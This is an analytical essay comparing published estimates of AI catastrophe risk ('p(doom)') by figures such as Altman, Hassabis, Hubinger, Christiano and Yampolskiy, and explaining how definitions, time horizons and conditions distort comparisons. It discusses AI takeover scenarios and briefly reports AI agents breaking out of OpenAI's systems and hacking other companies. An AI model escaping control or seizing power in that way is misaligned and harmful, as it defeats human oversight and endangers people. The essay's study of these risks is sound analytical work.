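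The blog post came up again in May 2023, when Altman testified under oath to a US Senate subcommittee. Senator Richard Blumenthal read out the line about the greatest threat and suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, and Altman replied about jobs. Later, after another witness remarked that Altman had not described his worst fear, Altman said it was that the industry would cause "significant harm to the world". In January he had told an interviewer that the bad case was "lights out for all of us". His answer to the Senate was much milder and could cover anything from mass fraud to extinction. Two weeks after the hearing, he signed the statement on extinction.

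Since then Altman has talked more about uncertainty than about odds. In July 2025 he told the podcaster Theo Von that "no one knows what happens next". Lichtenberg (2025) put that line in the headline of *Sam Altman reveals his fears for humanity*. In October Mathias Döpfner, who runs the publisher Axel Springer, interviewed Altman for the first episode of MD MEETS. Altman would say only that the probability of doom was above zero and big enough to take seriously.

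Two weeks later he told the economist Tyler Cowen that he worried more about AI persuading people by accident than about an AI that set out to take over, according to Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025). He was saying which danger he thinks people should pay more attention to, but he didn't give odds for either, and an accidental loss of influence over events could also end in catastrophe. In September 2026 he told Axios that models were becoming superhuman in many ways and that "we are just sailing in unknown waters".

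*Is the AI doomsday narrative the product of a Big Tech conspiracy?*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Altman began to play down the risk of extinction in public as investors and regulators put more pressure on OpenAI. His language did become less dramatic, but he may also have become more hopeful for reasons unrelated to that pressure. Windows Central's *We have this magic, Not magic* reports that he thinks AI will be smart enough to prevent AI from destroying humanity. Someone who came to believe this after 2015 would have good reason to lower their p(doom). Since Altman gave no number before or after, we can't tell whether his estimate fell or he just became more careful about how he talked.

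### Hassabis and Legg

For years Hassabis has refused to give a number, and unlike Altman he has explained why. *Notes on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast with Demis Hassabis* summarises what he said about p(doom) in February 2024 on Hard Fork, a New York Times podcast. He argued that nobody knows, since Hinton and LeCun disagree, so it is nonsense to put a probability on catastrophe. He was sure only that the risk was "non-zero" and worth researching carefully. He hoped to have a better answer in five years, which would be early 2029.

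Hinton responded to the same disagreement by adjusting his number instead of withholding it. Even if he never stated a number publicly, Hassabis would need at least a rough idea of whether the chance of a catastrophe was nearer to 0.1% or 30% if he had to decide how much of DeepMind's budget to spend on preventing one.

Hassabis made a better argument to Lex Fridman in July 2025, when he said that a number would imply a precision that isn't there. This is a fair objection to telling the public "17%", because listeners tend to assume that somebody has calculated it. He also called the risk "definitely non-zero" and "probably non-negligible". The second phrase is more informative, because it excludes odds as low as LeCun's asteroid comparison implies. In late 2025 he returned to "non-zero" when talking to Mike Allen of Axios, and again dismissed exact percentages as nonsense "because no one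 knows", according to TeamDay's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis with Axios' Mike Allen*.

His colleagues answer similarly. In August 2026 Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, told Fortune "It's not zero" and said that anything beyond that would be guessing. Sundar Pichai, who runs Google, told Fridman in 2025 that he was optimistic about p(doom) but that "the underlying risk is actually pretty high". He is optimistic because he expects people to unite against the danger if it becomes serious enough, and the "underlying risk" is what he thinks we would face if they didn't.

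Shane Legg, who founded DeepMind with Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, did give numbers in 2011. He was answering separate questions from Alexander Kruel, a contributor to LessWrong, about when human-level AI would arrive, what badly made AI might do, and how quickly an AI could improve itself. Legg gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. On extinction, he distinguished between whether it would ever happen and whether it would happen within a year of something like human-level AI. He thought humans would probably die out at some point and that technology would probably play a part. His estimate for extinction within that year was "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%."

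He added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. His answer of 5–50% shows that someone as uncertain as Hassabis can still answer the question. Listeners can tell from it that neither a catastrophe nor its absence would surprise him, and nobody could mistake it for the result of a calculation.

Because Legg answered the questions separately, we can combine them. An even chance of human-level AI by 2028, multiplied by a 5–50% chance of extinction within the following year, gives the chance that both happen by about the end of 2029:

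0.5 × 5% = 2.5%

0.5 × 50% = 25%

His answers in 2011 implied a 2.5–25% chance of human extinction by AI by the end of 2029. The chance would be lower if he assumed the AI would be badly made, as the question may have invited him to. The usually quoted "5–50%" is about twice as high because it applies only if human-level AI has arrived.

In October 2023 Legg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he still saw an even chance of artificial general intelligence by 2028, but he didn't give new odds of extinction. Legg also signed the 2023 statement. He gave his 5–50% estimate 15 years ago, more than 11 years before the release of ChatGPT, though at least one compiled list dates it to 2025.

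### Who moved

Of the four company heads, only Altman has clearly changed his public position. He went from joking about the end of the world to declining to estimate its probability. He has never given a percentage, so the change is in how he talks about the risk. Hassabis has never given one either, and his answer has stayed almost the same since 2024.

Musk's percentages have stayed between 10% and 20% since March 2024, whether he was talking about annihilation, AI that "goes bad" or an unspecified negative scenario. Amodei's have stayed between 10% and 25% since October 2023. AI improved a lot over that time, and a forecaster who was revising a careful estimate would probably have changed it at least slightly and explained why.

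## What safety researchers and commentators have said

Safety researchers and commentators have given odds of AI catastrophe from about 2% to 99.999999%. Some people's odds also seem to change a lot. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, went from about 20% to above 80% in two years, and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic went from about 80% to "above 10%" in three. Hendrycks probably changed his mind, but Hubinger was answering a different question the second time.

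### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's reply

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage where a language model learns from huge amounts of text. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* quotes him accusing both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build self-improving superintelligence. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he left two months before his shares in Anthropic would have vested, and said he had nothing to gain by talking up the company's value.

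The most quoted part of Coxon's post contains no probability. He wrote that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all" by the end of the decade, and "could" fits any chance above zero. Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." In the rest of his reply, reported in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he said he believed Anthropic was trying its best, but that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (getting it to do what people intend) and was not clearly on track to solve the problem.

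The two men were using different deadlines, Coxon's around 2030 and Hubinger's in September 2036. Because Hubinger began by agreeing with Coxon, readers could easily attach his number to Coxon's date. Axios opened its story by saying that AI could destroy humans "this decade", and Shendruk may have moved Hubinger's deadline to 2030 for the same reason. If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance by September 2036 would mean a chance of only a little over 4% by the end of 2030.

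Some outlets also misreported the "greater than" sign in Hubinger's estimate. Fortune (2026) correctly quoted the estimate as greater than 10%, but KEYT, a Californian broadcaster, reported it as under 10%. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, omitted the sign from the headline, and the article's summary added the condition "without proper safeguards", which is not in Hubinger's post.

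ZMINA's *Anthropic researcher puts risk of AI wiping out humanity at over 10%* (2026), which relays a BBC report, says that Hubinger was worried about models that might soon improve themselves and called the risk from those that existed in September 2026 "low". In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport thinks Hubinger probably meant instead language-model agents that run for days without supervision, with hacking tools and few limits on what they may do. Newport doubts that such agents can become superintelligent on their own, and says companies could simply stop building them. Newport may be right about the danger, but his reading doesn't fit Hubinger's post very well, since the next sentence of the post is about superintelligence.

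### Hubinger's earlier figures

In October 2023, in an online argument about whether to halt AI development, Hubinger wrote that he tended to put "P(doom) around 80%". He mentioned the figure to show that he was on the pessimistic side, then argued that a global halt was unworkable. He preferred laws that would stop companies from building larger models until they could show it was safe to continue. He didn't define doom or give a time frame for it.

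He was more positive about existing models two years later, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), posted under the username evhub. He thought most current language models were "pretty well aligned", and said that if he had to choose between what Claude 3 Opus would want after long reflection and what an average human would want, he would probably pick Claude. But he remained very worried about future models.

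Someone who had only the two numbers might conclude that Hubinger's p(doom) fell from 80% to just above 10%. But the 2026 figure is a lower limit on the chance of a much narrower event. It leaves out any extinction after September 2036 and any future in which AI takes control and leaves people alive. Suppose he still gave existential catastrophe an 80% chance, expected half of it to come within ten years, and thought that half of those early catastrophes would kill everyone:

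80% × 0.5 × 0.5 = 20%

He could then truthfully have written ">10%". (The two halves are invented.) He could also have written it if his overall figure had dropped to 15%. His praise for current models would be a reason to lower the figure, and the lack of a plan for superintelligence would be a reason to keep it high. The 2023 and 2026 figures are therefore not comparable and don't show whether his estimate rose or fell.

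### Figures that moved, and some very wide ranges

| Person | Date | Figure | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dan Hendrycks | about 2021 | about 20% | p(doom) |
| Dan Hendrycks | December 2023 | above 80% | p(doom) |
| Scott Aaronson | March 2023 | about 2% | the race to build generative AI is a central cause of human extinction |
| Scott Aaronson | October 2026 | 5–50% | humans doom themselves and AI helps to cause it |
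| Jan Leike | July 2023 | 10–90% | p(doom) |
| Emmett Shear | mid-2023 | 5–50% | p(doom) |
| Scott Alexander | March 2023 | about 33% | AI destroys humanity |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | 2023 | 60% | p(doom) |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | September 2025 | 70% | p(doom) |
| Vitalik Buterin | August 2025 | 12% | p(doom) |

Hendrycks's estimate changed more than any other in the table. The usual citations of his two figures don't explain the change, but his own work suggests a reason. In March 2023 he published a paper arguing that competition would push companies and armies to hand more and more decisions to AI, and that the systems best at gaining influence would spread at the expense of the rest. Someone persuaded by that argument would expect trouble even if engineers learned to build safe AI, because a less careful competitor could still win. OpenAI also released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between his two estimates.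 Either the argument or the releases could have changed his mind, but without a definition of doom, the two figures may also refer to different outcomes.

Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas, gave two different 2% figures in 2023 that people sometimes confuse. One is his estimate of the chance that the generative AI race, which he dates from around the founding of OpenAI, plays a central causal role in human extinction. *Quantitative Estimates of AI Risk*, a table by AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI experts, lists this estimate with its definition. The other, which he called his "Faust parameter", is the highest risk of existential catastrophe he would accept in exchange for humanity learning the answers to its greatest questions. He said it might be as high as 0.02. Someone who thought AI perfectly safe could give the same answer, because the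 figure measures how much risk he would accept, not how much he expects.

His 5–50% comes from an October 2026 interview about AI's progress in mathematics. He said the figure depended on the definition of doom, and he was counting "all kinds of scenarios where humans doom themselves" in which AI plays a causal role. A nuclear war that AI helped to start could count even if many people survived. In 2023, such a war would have counted only if it killed everyone and the AI race was a central cause. The change in definition could therefore explain most of the difference between 2% and 50%.

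If the 5% at the bottom of his range is his figure for extinction, the strictest definition, then he has probably become more worried since 2023. It would also be more than twice the risk he was then willing to accept, even in exchange for the answers to everything.

Leike and Shear gave wide ranges without tying them to different definitions. Leike gave 10–90% in July 2023, just after OpenAI had made him co-lead of a new team meant to solve the alignment of superintelligence within four years. One way to read his range is that he would buy the $100 ticket for less than $10 and sell it for more than $90, but wouldn't trade at any price in between. That attitude is coherent, but it is little help to anyone deciding how much to spend on safety.

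Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, complaining that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products", and joined Anthropic. He did not give new odds when he resigned. His earlier range was so wide that he could have become several times more or less worried without needing to change it.

Shear, who co-founded the streaming site Twitch, gave his estimate of 5–50% in a podcast interview a few months before he spent three days as OpenAI's interim chief executive. Shane Legg used the same two numbers in 2011 for extinction within a year of human-level AI, and Aaronson used them in 2026 for a range of definitions. A list that shows "5–50%" beside all three names makes them appear to agree.

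Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, said in a March 2023 essay on why he was less of a doomer than some people that he went "back and forth more than I can really justify" but would say around 33% if forced. He thought much depended on whether AI good enough to help with alignment research would arrive before AI able to kill everyone. Someone who wavers like this might say 25% one month and 40% the next without having learned anything new.

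Mowshowitz, who writes a long weekly newsletter about AI, raised his stated odds of doom from 60% to 70%, which cut his odds of avoiding it by a quarter, from 40% to 30%. Over a hundred newsletters' worth of material could have contributed to the change, and the number alone doesn't show which parts changed his estimate.

Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 12% on Liron Shapira's podcast Doom Debates. At least one published table had earlier listed his estimate as 10%. Nobody can estimate these odds to within two points, so it is best to treat the two figures as the same estimate, even though 12% sounds more carefully worked out.

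AI Impacts also lists some less famous researchers whose estimates seem to change. Katja Grace, who founded the group, gave a 7% chance in 2022 that AI destroys the world. In 2023 she gave a 19% chance of a bad future in which AI agents with bad goals control most of the world's thinking work. The second event sounds broader, since a future can be bad without the world ending. She may not have become more worried.

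Stuart Armstrong's later estimate is lower, even though it seems to cover a broader event. In 2014 he put the chance of humanity not surviving at 33–50%, in the context of superintelligence. In 2020 he gave 5–30% for AI threatening humanity's survival or permanently limiting its potential. He could have held the same opinion both times if the 2014 figure was conditional on superintelligence arriving and the 2020 one wasn't. Someone who thought superintelligence had an even chance of arriving would halve 33–50% to about 17–25%, which is within the later range.

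Joseph Carlsmith, by contrast, was answering the same question both times when he raised his estimate of the odds of AI catastrophe from 5% in 2021 to above 10% in 2022, so his revision is much easier to interpret.

### Yudkowsky

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has long expected AI to kill everyone. Different lists give his estimate as above 90%, above 95% or above 99%. These are lower limits, so all three can be true, but a 90% chance of extinction leaves humanity a one-in-ten chance of surviving, while 99% leaves one in a hundred.

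AI Impacts gives Eliezer Yudkowsky's estimate as "~1", or nearly certain, and cites his 2022 essay about why AI is likely to be lethal. In the passage behind that number, he wrote that practically all the difficulty of alignment lay in getting to "less than certainty of killing literally everyone". He was describing what would happen if somebody built a very powerful AI with anything like the methods of the time, and he didn't offer a p(doom). The number is therefore conditional on someone building such an AI, and his overall figure would be lower if he thought governments might prevent that.

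The book that he published with Nate Soares in September 2025, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same condition in its title. Soares gave a figure in 2021 that shows how much the condition can matter. AI Impacts lists him at 77% for an existential catastrophe by 2070 from AI that can plan and act strategically. This may look too low for a man who would put "everyone dies" on a book cover, but it needn't be. If he thought it 80% likely that somebody would build such AI by then, and 96% likely that it would end in catastrophe if they did, he would get:

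0.8 × 0.96 ≈ 77%

Yudkowsky's p(doom) also has little room to rise. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res [Soares] and Sabien, 2026), a post marking the first anniversary of the book of the same name, reviews a year in which AI agents had broken out of OpenAI's systems and hacked other companies. After reading the post, someone at 10% could easily double their estimate, but someone at 99% could add at most one percentage point. A person whose p(doom) hardly changes may therefore be ignoring the evidence, or may have expected it.

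Good news is a better test than bad news, because Yudkowsky's figure has plenty of room to fall. He and his co-authors began the anniversary post by celebrating "still being alive and fighting", but another year of survival is weak evidence against the book, since nobody had yet built the superintelligence it warns about.

### Yampolskiy's nines

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, gives the highest odds of any well-known person. In April 2024, news reports gave his p(doom) as 99.999999%. That June, after he appeared on Lex Fridman's podcast, the reported figure was 99.9% within the next hundred years.

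The two estimates, given two months apart, look almost identical on a chart. But the first gives humanity a one in 100 million chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the second gives it a one in 1,000 chance, which is 100,000 times higher.

He probably hadn't changed his mind, and the hundred-year horizon may be enough to explain the gap. He told Fridman that controlling superintelligence for ever would be like building a perpetual motion machine. His point was that the controls would have to work every time, for as long as the AI existed, while a single bad enough failure would be the end of us. On this view the risk keeps accumulating. If the chance of a fatal failure were about 6.7% a year, the chance of at least one would be:

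after 100 years: 1 − 0.933¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.9%

after 267 years: 1 − 0.933²⁶⁷ ≈ 99.999999%

Each additional century adds three more nines, so he could give both figures without changing his opinion about the yearly risk. Even so, he could justify eight nines only if he were almost completely sure that the argument was right. If he allowed a 1% chance that people can keep superintelligence under control, his estimate could be no higher than 99%.

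## Different questions under one name

Hinton, Musk and Hubinger have seldom said exactly what question they are answering when they give odds, but Paul Christiano usually does. He helped invent the standard method of training language models on people's ratings of their answers, led alignment work at OpenAI until 2021, and now heads the non-profit Alignment Research Center. His stated odds of disaster range from 4% to 90%, and because he says what each figure refers to, we can check how much of that range comes from differences in the questions.

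### Christiano in spring 2023

In March 2023, Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023) gave Christiano's estimate as 10–20%. The next month, the podcast Bankless asked him for the chances of "the AI alignment doom scenario playing out". Fortune (2023) quotes two answers from him: maybe a "50-50 chance of doom" shortly after AI reaches human level, and a 10–20% chance of an AI takeover in which many or most people die.

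Some people misinterpreted these numbers, so later that month he published a post that answered each version of the question separately.

| Where | Event | Time horizon | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Podcast | "doom" | shortly after human-level AI | about 50% |
| Podcast | AI takeover, with many or most people dead | none | 10–20% |
| Post | AI takeover | none | 22% |
| Post | takeover by AI that humans build | none | 15% |
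| Post | takeover by AI that other AI builds later | none | 7% |
| Post | most humans die | within 10 years of powerful AI | 20% |
| Post | most humans die because of a takeover | within 10 years of powerful AI | 11% |
| Post | most humans die for other reasons, such as war | within 10 years of powerful AI | 9% |
| Post | humanity irreversibly messes up its future | within 10 years of powerful AI | 46% |

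By "powerful AI" he meant AI good enough to make human labour obsolete. The 46% is the sum of three parts that don't overlap:

22% (takeover) + 9% (mass death without a takeover) + 15% (everything else) = 46%

The last part covers other ways people could ruin their future while technology is changing very fast, such as setting up a permanent dystopia. So in 100 equally likely futures, AI takes over in 22, and in 11 of those most people die within ten years. Most people also die in nine of the futures without a takeover. In 15 more, most people live but the future is permanently worse, and in the other 54 humanity avoids all of these outcomes.

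Both podcast answers fit the post. The "50-50" is close to the 46%, and the 10–20% range includes the 11% for a takeover that kills most people. The gap between 46% and 50% isn't meaningful, because Christiano told readers to treat his numbers as having half a significant figure and said he might answer 50% one day and 33% or 66% the next.

That month, a person could have quoted Christiano's p(doom) as 11%, 20%, 22% or 46%, because each was his estimate for a different question. None of these was his estimate of the chance of human extinction, since by "most humans" he meant more than half.

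A reader who commented on the post put the chance of an irreversibly worse future at 80–90%, and had thought Christiano's figure was closer to 20% than to 50%. Using 85% and 20%, the apparent gap between them was 65 points. Christiano's figure for the same question was actually 46%, which reduced the gap to 39 points. Comparing answers to the same question therefore removed 40% of the apparent gap, and the rest was real disagreement.

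Other people's answers also depend on the definition. In a June 2023 comment on *If your AGI x-risk estimates are low*, Matthew Barnett, who studies the likely course of AI progress, gave a single-digit p(doom) if doom means that AI suddenly takes over and quickly kills everyone, and a higher one if it means human extinction or disempowerment from any cause. Noah Smith, who writes about economics, told Shapira on Doom Debates that the risk of total extinction was 0.1%. On a later appearance, he said his figure for the collapse of civilisation would have been maybe 1%.

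Interviewers sometimes ask about an unusual event. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, quotes an interviewer who asked Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google DeepMind, for the probability that she herself would die from AI before 2100. She said about 20%, off the top of her head. She could die in an AI-made pandemic that most people survive, or AI could cause extinction in 2110, after she had died of something else. Her 20% is a p(doom) only if we assume that AI will kill either everybody or nobody, and that any extinction would happen this century.

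### Christiano in autumn 2026

Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation in September 2026, and gave new figures then and in November.

| Date and venue | Answer | Event | Time horizon | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 September, written statement | 4% | catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | one year | none |
| 9 September, written statement | 15% | catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | three years | none |
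| 9 November, Hinton Lectures | "high risk" | AI takeover | three years | none |
| 9 November, Hinton Lectures | "something like a coin flip" | AI takeover | three years | developers go as fast as possible |
| 16 November, Dwarkesh Patel's podcast | "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" | AI takeover | one year | none |
| 16 November, Dwarkesh Patel's podcast | "significantly more" than 10% | AI takeover | one year | developers go full speed ahead |

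The September figures come from a footnote to Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026). He said they show roughly how big he thinks the problem is, and that he had no model that could produce precise or stable estimates.

At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, he called the risk of an AI takeover high, then explained what he meant. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him describing a world where AI systems "call the shots" and where anyone who wanted to stop them, including Donald Trump, would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die, but his definition doesn't require any deaths. "Loss of control" in September and "takeover" in November therefore seem to refer to nearly the same event.

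The 15% he gave in September and the coin flip he gave in November can't be compared directly, so they don't show that his estimate more than tripled in two months. Unlike the 15%, the coin flip applies only if companies build as fast as they can, and he doesn't expect them to, according to Dellinger (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Tells Audience an AI Accident Is the Most Likely*.

Christiano has given odds of about 50% for three different things. The first, on the 2023 podcast, was doom shortly after human-level AI. The second, in his replies to readers of the 2023 post, was a takeover by human-built AI if nobody makes any effort to avoid one. (He put this at 15% with realistic efforts, and put an eventual takeover at 80–90% if nobody ever made any effort.) The third, the coin flip of 2026, is by far the most alarming, because it has a deadline in 2029 and already allows for the possibility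 that AI won't be capable enough by then.

Dellinger also quotes Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety research group Redwood Research. Shlegeris put the odds at "maybe 20%" that within a year, misaligned AI would stop people from going about life normally. His figure is twice Christiano's one-year figure of around 10%, but he was counting wars and the release of bioweapons as well as death and enslavement, so the two men may agree about the chance of a takeover.

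### Converting between assumptions

Anyone who wants to compare a conditional figure with an overall one needs to know how likely the condition is. The full formula adds the risk from futures without superintelligence:

P(catastrophe) = P(superintelligence) × P(catastrophe, if superintelligence) + P(no superintelligence) × P(catastrophe, if no superintelligence)

Suppose someone gives superintelligence a 40% chance of arriving by 2100, catastrophe a 50% chance if it does, and catastrophe a 5% chance if it doesn't, perhaps because a terrorist could use weaker AI to design a virus:

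0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 5% = 23%

The first term, the probability that superintelligence arrives, usually matters most. Suppose two people agree that superintelligence would be 50% likely to end in catastrophe and that weaker AI is harmless. If one thinks superintelligence is 20% likely to arrive and the other thinks it is 90% likely, their overall figures will be 10% and 45%. Since they disagree about the pace of progress, arguing about alignment won't bring those figures together.

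We can use the formula to check whether Christiano's November answers fit together. In Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, he gives "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if the industry does not slow down. If the chance is the same in each of the next three years, the chance that it arrives at some point in those years is:

1 − (2/3)³ ≈ 70%

The coin flip also assumes that nobody slows down. If all the risk of a takeover comes from superintelligence, the risk once it exists must be:

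50% ÷ 70% ≈ 71%

That is high, but it fits Patel's summary of the interview. According to Patel, Christiano thinks no current approach has better than even odds of letting us control superintelligence. Multiplying 71% by the one-third chance that superintelligence arrives in the first year gives a one-year risk of about 24% at full speed, or somewhat less if a takeover took months to follow. Christiano had called this risk "significantly more" than 10%, so his statements in Toronto and on the podcast a week later are consistent. His overall figure of around 10% can be lower because he expects at least some companies to slow down.

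### Converting between time horizons

To compare figures for different periods, the usual method is to assume that the risk is the same every year. People then have to survive each decade in turn, so the chance of getting through 30 years is the chance of getting through ten, multiplied by itself three times. Working backwards from 10% and 20% over 30 years gives the risk over ten:

1 − 0.9^(1/3) ≈ 3.5%

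1 − 0.8^(1/3) ≈ 7.2%

In the other direction, 10% over ten years becomes about 27% over 30. Someone who keeps saying "10%" while shortening the period from 30 years to ten has therefore nearly tripled their estimate for the next decade, from 3.5% to 10%. Hinton may have done this in September 2026. He had used other periods before. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes him suggesting 10% over 20 years, or about 5% over ten, as a figure to give governments.

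The conversion can also reveal differences between people whose figures look alike. Hubinger's "above 10%" and Christiano's 15% were published a day apart. Hubinger was talking about ten years and Christiano about three. At a constant yearly risk, 15% over three years becomes about 42% over ten:

1 − 0.85^(10/3) ≈ 42%

They were also talking about different events: AI killing everyone, for Hubinger, and people losing control of AI, for Christiano. In 2023 Christiano thought about half of takeovers would kill most people within ten years. With a 42% chance of takeover, that makes a 21% chance that most people die. His chance of everyone dying would be lower, so he and Hubinger may well agree.

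The 42% deserves little weight because the risk from AI is unlikely to be the same every year. An AI too weak to take over poses no risk of a takeover, however many years pass. The risk should rise as AI gets more capable, and it might fall again if people learn to control it. Christiano's own figures imply a rising risk. A steady 4% a year would come to 11.5% over three years, but he said 15%, which implies about 5.9% a year in the second and third years. Assigning his 2023 figures to calendar years requires a forecast of when powerful AI will arrive, because his ten years begin only then.

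Uncertainty about the size of the danger also makes it unreliable to convert odds from one time span to another. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that AI is harmless and a 50% chance that it carries a 20% risk of catastrophe every year. Their overall risk is about 45% over ten years and 50% over 30. It rises little after the first decade because a dangerous AI would very likely have caused a catastrophe by then, so if ten years pass safely, AI is probably harmless. Converting the 45% by assuming a constant yearly risk would give 83% over 30 years instead of 50%.

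Some estimates have no time horizon. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* quotes Emad Mostaque, who founded the image-generation company Stability AI, giving a p(doom) of 50% over "an undefined time period". If he meant the next 20 years, he is one of the more worried people in the industry, but if he meant the next thousand, he may not be very worried about a catastrophe in his lifetime.

### Converting between a person's own view and an adjusted one

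Someone with an independent impression of 40% and an all-things-considered estimate of 25% can honestly give either number. The 25% is the one to act on, such as when deciding whether to save for retirement, because ignoring other people's opinions would throw away information. The 40% is more useful to someone collecting opinions, who wants to know what this person's own reasoning adds. Hinton's "more than 50%" was an independent impression, while his "10 to 20%" took other people's opinions into account. Listeners can rarely work out one number from the other, since hardly anyone says how much weight they give to other people's opinions or what those opinions are.

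If everyone reports adjusted figures, experts seem to agree more than they do. Suppose three researchers independently estimate 60%, 10% and 5%, an average of 25%. If each then moves halfway to the average without learning anything new about AI, they report 42.5%, 17.5% and 15%. The average is still 25%, but the gap between the highest and lowest figures has halved.

Christiano called his September figures "all-things-considered", which would normally mean that he had taken other people's opinions into account. But in 2023 he used the same phrase to tell a reader that his estimates allowed for people doing their best to prevent a disaster. Someone could allow for those efforts while ignoring everyone else's opinion. He may have meant the phrase in both senses in September.

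### A survey that changed the wording

Interviews are a poor way to measure the effect of wording, since the speaker, the date and the audience usually change along with the question. A survey can change the wording while keeping those other factors steady. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals, and asked different groups of them differently worded questions about extinction.

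In one version of the question, respondents gave the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the human species. The median answer was 5%. In another version, the outcome was the same but the cause was "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and the median was 10%. A third version added "within the next 100 years" to the first, and the median was again 5%.

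Extinction because people can't control advanced AI is one way that AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances overall. Yet its median estimate was higher, at 10%. The two medians come from different groups, so no single researcher may have made this error, but the researchers as a whole gave higher odds when the question described how the disaster would happen. Psychologists have found that, on many other subjects too, people often judge a specific story more likely than a vaguer one that includes it, because the specific one is easier to imagine.

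The doubling may also overstate the effect. People tend to answer in round numbers, and few answer between 5% and 10%, so a fairly small shift in opinion can move the median from one to the other.

The median was the same with or without a 100-year deadline, even though a question without a deadline covers all of the future. Perhaps the researchers thought nearly all the danger would come within 100 years, or perhaps they didn't think much about the deadline. In the second case, converting their answers from one time horizon to another would be pointless.

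An earlier survey used looser wording. According to *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, 48% of the 738 researchers who answered in 2022 saw at least a 10% chance that the outcome of AI would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". Extinction is only an example, so a respondent could also count a world dictatorship. The question didn't ask about extinction alone, though the 48% is often quoted as the share of researchers who see a one-in-ten chance of it.

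### Two objections to p(doom)

A better definition of doom wouldn't resolve Yudkowsky and Soares's objection to p(doom). In a note to *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, they call it "defeatist" to give one probability when people could give several, one for each way that society might respond. Someone with a high p(doom) may think the world can't prevent a catastrophe, or that it can but won't. If most worried experts believe the second and the public assumes they believe the first, people may give up trying to prevent a disaster they could have stopped.

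Suppose Ana and Ben both have a p(doom) of 50%. Ana thinks the risk is 50% whatever governments do. Ben thinks it is 90% without a treaty to stop the race and 10% with one, and gives the treaty an even chance:

0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 10% = 50%

Ana has no reason to campaign for the treaty, while Ben thinks it would cut the risk by 80 percentage points. A politician who heard only their p(doom)s would think they agreed.

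The objection is a good one, and Christiano's November answers partly meet it. He put the risk at about 50% if companies race, and said that even with realistic policy responses it "remains exceptionally high". With a number for the second case, governments could have judged how much their policies might achieve. But these conditions are hard to define too. When Christiano estimated the risk with "no effort" to avoid a takeover, he admitted that the answer depended heavily on what that meant, because even a company that cares only about profit will do some safety work to get a product that functions. The overall figure is still useful to someone deciding where to live or whether to have children, because they have to plan for whatever governments will do.

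Isaac King went further in 2024, arguing that the term p(doom) does active harm and that people who worry about AI should stop using it. He points out that definitions, deadlines and conditions vary, with some people assuming that human-level AI arrives and others assuming superintelligence. His main objection is that each version leads to a different argument. The chance of catastrophe in the next few years depends heavily on whether language models can reach human level. That question is irrelevant to the chance of catastrophe given superintelligence, where the argument should be about how hard alignment is. Two people who compare p(doom)s may never find out which of these they disagree about. King also thinks the term is unpersuasive.

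Dropping the term would help only if people asked a better question instead, and they can do that without dropping it. When Shapira asked the political streamer Destiny for a p(doom), Destiny first asked whether this meant the destruction of the whole planet, over what period, and whether only AI counted. Shapira replied that doom was "a variable definition" and let him choose. Within about half a minute, Destiny gave an answer that other people can use, putting the chance of zero humans remaining, from AI or any other cause, at less than 1% in the next hundred years.

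### What shifting definitions cannot explain

Researchers who answered the same question in the 2023 survey still disagreed widely. The mean answers to the three versions were between 14% and 19%, well above the medians of 5% and 10%, because a minority gave very high odds. Changing the wording at most doubled the median, but two people who read the same wording could easily differ by a factor of ten or more.

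Definitions also can't explain why one person gives a new figure for the same event over the same period. Joseph Carlsmith did this when he moved from 5% to above 10%. Christiano may have done it with his one-year estimate, which was 4% in September and "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" in November. Both of Christiano's figures were for nearly the same event, and neither assumed that companies would race.

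The November wording is loose enough to leave some doubt, because it could also describe his September estimate of 4%. Measured by ratios, 4% is more like 10% than 1%, since 10% is two and a half times 4%, and 4% is four times 1%.

But Christiano also gave reasons for being more worried. According to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026), he pointed to the hundreds of mathematical results that systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had produced in about a month. He had told his audience in Toronto that the previous three to six months had been "extremely alarming" to people who follow the field closely. He wouldn't have needed to cite new evidence if he were only answering a different question, so he had probably changed his mind, though we can't tell by how much from his two figures.

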